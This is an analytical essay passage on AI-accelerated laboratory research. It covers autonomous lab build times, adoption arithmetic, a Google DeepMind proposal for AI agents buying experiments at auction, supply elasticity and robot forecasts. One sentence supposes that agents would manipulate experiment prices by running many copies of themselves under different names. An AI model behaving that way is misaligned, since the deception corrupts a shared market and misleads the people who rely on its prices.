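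A single laboratory can be built quickly. Medra, a San Francisco company, says it took 77 days to build what it calls the largest autonomous laboratory in the United States, and that it opened the laboratory in April 2026. Its founder, Michelle Lee, also says that developing a new test and tuning its settings often takes months. A new laboratory may therefore be ready well before its experiments work.

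Building hundreds of laboratories at once would be harder, because they would compete for the same instruments and engineers. Suppose each laboratory becomes ten times as fast when it switches to robots and AI. If 1% of a field's laboratories have switched after one year and the share then doubles every year, the field's total research speed rises 9% in the first year, 26% in the fourth and 74% in the seventh. If 10% switched in the first year, the field would speed up by 90% that year. Gradual adoption would therefore prevent an early jump only if few laboratories switched at first.

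### Buying experiments at auction

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI to make new ideas almost free, but they expect testing those ideas to stay expensive unless governments or companies invest heavily in laboratories. They propose a market in which AI scientists buy experiments, as a way to decide which ideas get tested while laboratories are scarce.

An agent would first register its idea with a time stamp. Other agents would then bet on whether it would work, and their bets would help set its price. A laboratory could buy a licence and run the test. If the idea worked, software would automatically pay a share of the proceeds to whoever proposed it. AI companies without laboratories could specialise in ideas, and automated laboratories in testing them.

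In an ordinary auction, an agent might win time on a spectrometer but fail to get the chemicals it needs. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest auctions in which agents bid for complete packages. The software that makes the automatic payments also can't verify that an experiment took place. Secure hardware in the instruments could sign each measurement, although someone might still put a false sample in the instrument.

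Higher prices would at first ration tests without increasing their number. If laboratories can run 100 tests a week and agents propose 10,000, the price rises until buyers want only 100. Those 100 tests may still produce more discoveries than before if higher prices lead buyers to choose better ideas to test.

It is uncertain whether AI agents can judge ideas well enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite work in which groups of agents accurately predicted which published findings would replicate. They also cite studies in which AI-generated ideas that looked new and promising failed when researchers tried them. Agents would also have an incentive to manipulate prices, for instance by running many copies of themselves under different names.

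The market could also reduce waste by paying for negative results, which scientists rarely publish. If three tests in ten repeat somebody else's unpublished failure, sharing the failures would let the same machines run about 1.4 times as many new tests. Selling this information is awkward, because a buyer who learns that a molecule failed has no further reason to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a register that shows an agent only that someone has already run a similar experiment, so that the agent has to pay to learn the outcome. But agents might trust old failures too much and abandon ideas that would work under slightly different conditions.

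To remove the shortage, high prices have to bring in new laboratories. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, η, the percentage by which the number of tests rises when the price rises 1%. If AI leads funders to spend ten times as much on experiments, price and quantity must together rise tenfold:

number of tests = 10^(η/(1+η)) times the old number

| Elasticity of supply (η) | Price per test | Tests run |
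|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x | 1x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| 4 | 1.6x | 6.3x |

For most equipment, η will be low in the first months, when laboratories can only run their existing machines for longer hours, and higher after manufacturers expand. The number of tests would therefore climb over several years even if all the money arrived at once. For some resources, η may stay close to zero. Paying more can't make a crop grow through an extra season this year, and large physics facilities take years to build. Patients are also limited, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that more personalised treatments would split them into ever smaller groups, making trials harder to fill. They expect acceleration to be "highly jagged", with fields that can check results by computer moving ahead first.

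A market would also favour buyers who expect a profit. A company with a promising battery could outbid a biologist studying an obscure worm, although obscure organisms have led to major discoveries. Tomašev and colleagues want governments to reserve computing power for basic science, and suggest funding this with a small levy on commercial deals. For neglected diseases, they propose guaranteed payments for successful treatments. These measures would affect who gets scarce machine time, but they would add capacity only if part of the money paid for new laboratories.

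### Forecasts for thinkers and for robots

The published forecasts suggest that thinking and bench work will speed up at different times. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher doesn't depend on laboratory robots. The Bayesian Investor blog forecasts that robots will match people at physical work by about 2030, on the assumption that progress on computer tasks carries over. Arslan estimates that humanoid laboratory robots will arrive in the mid-2030s or later, but the article gives no basis for this beyond her experience of running such laboratories.

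Some forecasts of the final gain deserve less weight. Rock-Torcivia quotes a claim by Cypris, a research-intelligence firm, that AI could cut the development time of some materials from 10–20 years to one or two. The same passage contains the claim that AI-assisted researchers make 44% more materials discoveries, which matches the figure in the study that MIT disowned.

Suppose AI had sped up the thinking in the 36-month project by 2028. If the blog is right about robots and they reach laboratories at once, bench work could catch up by 2030, and research speed would rise 84% a year from 2028 to 2030. If bench work took until 2038 to catch up, the rise would be 13% a year. Except in laboratories whose experiments already suit fixed machines, whether bench research speeds up suddenly or gradually therefore depends heavily on robots that don't yet exist.
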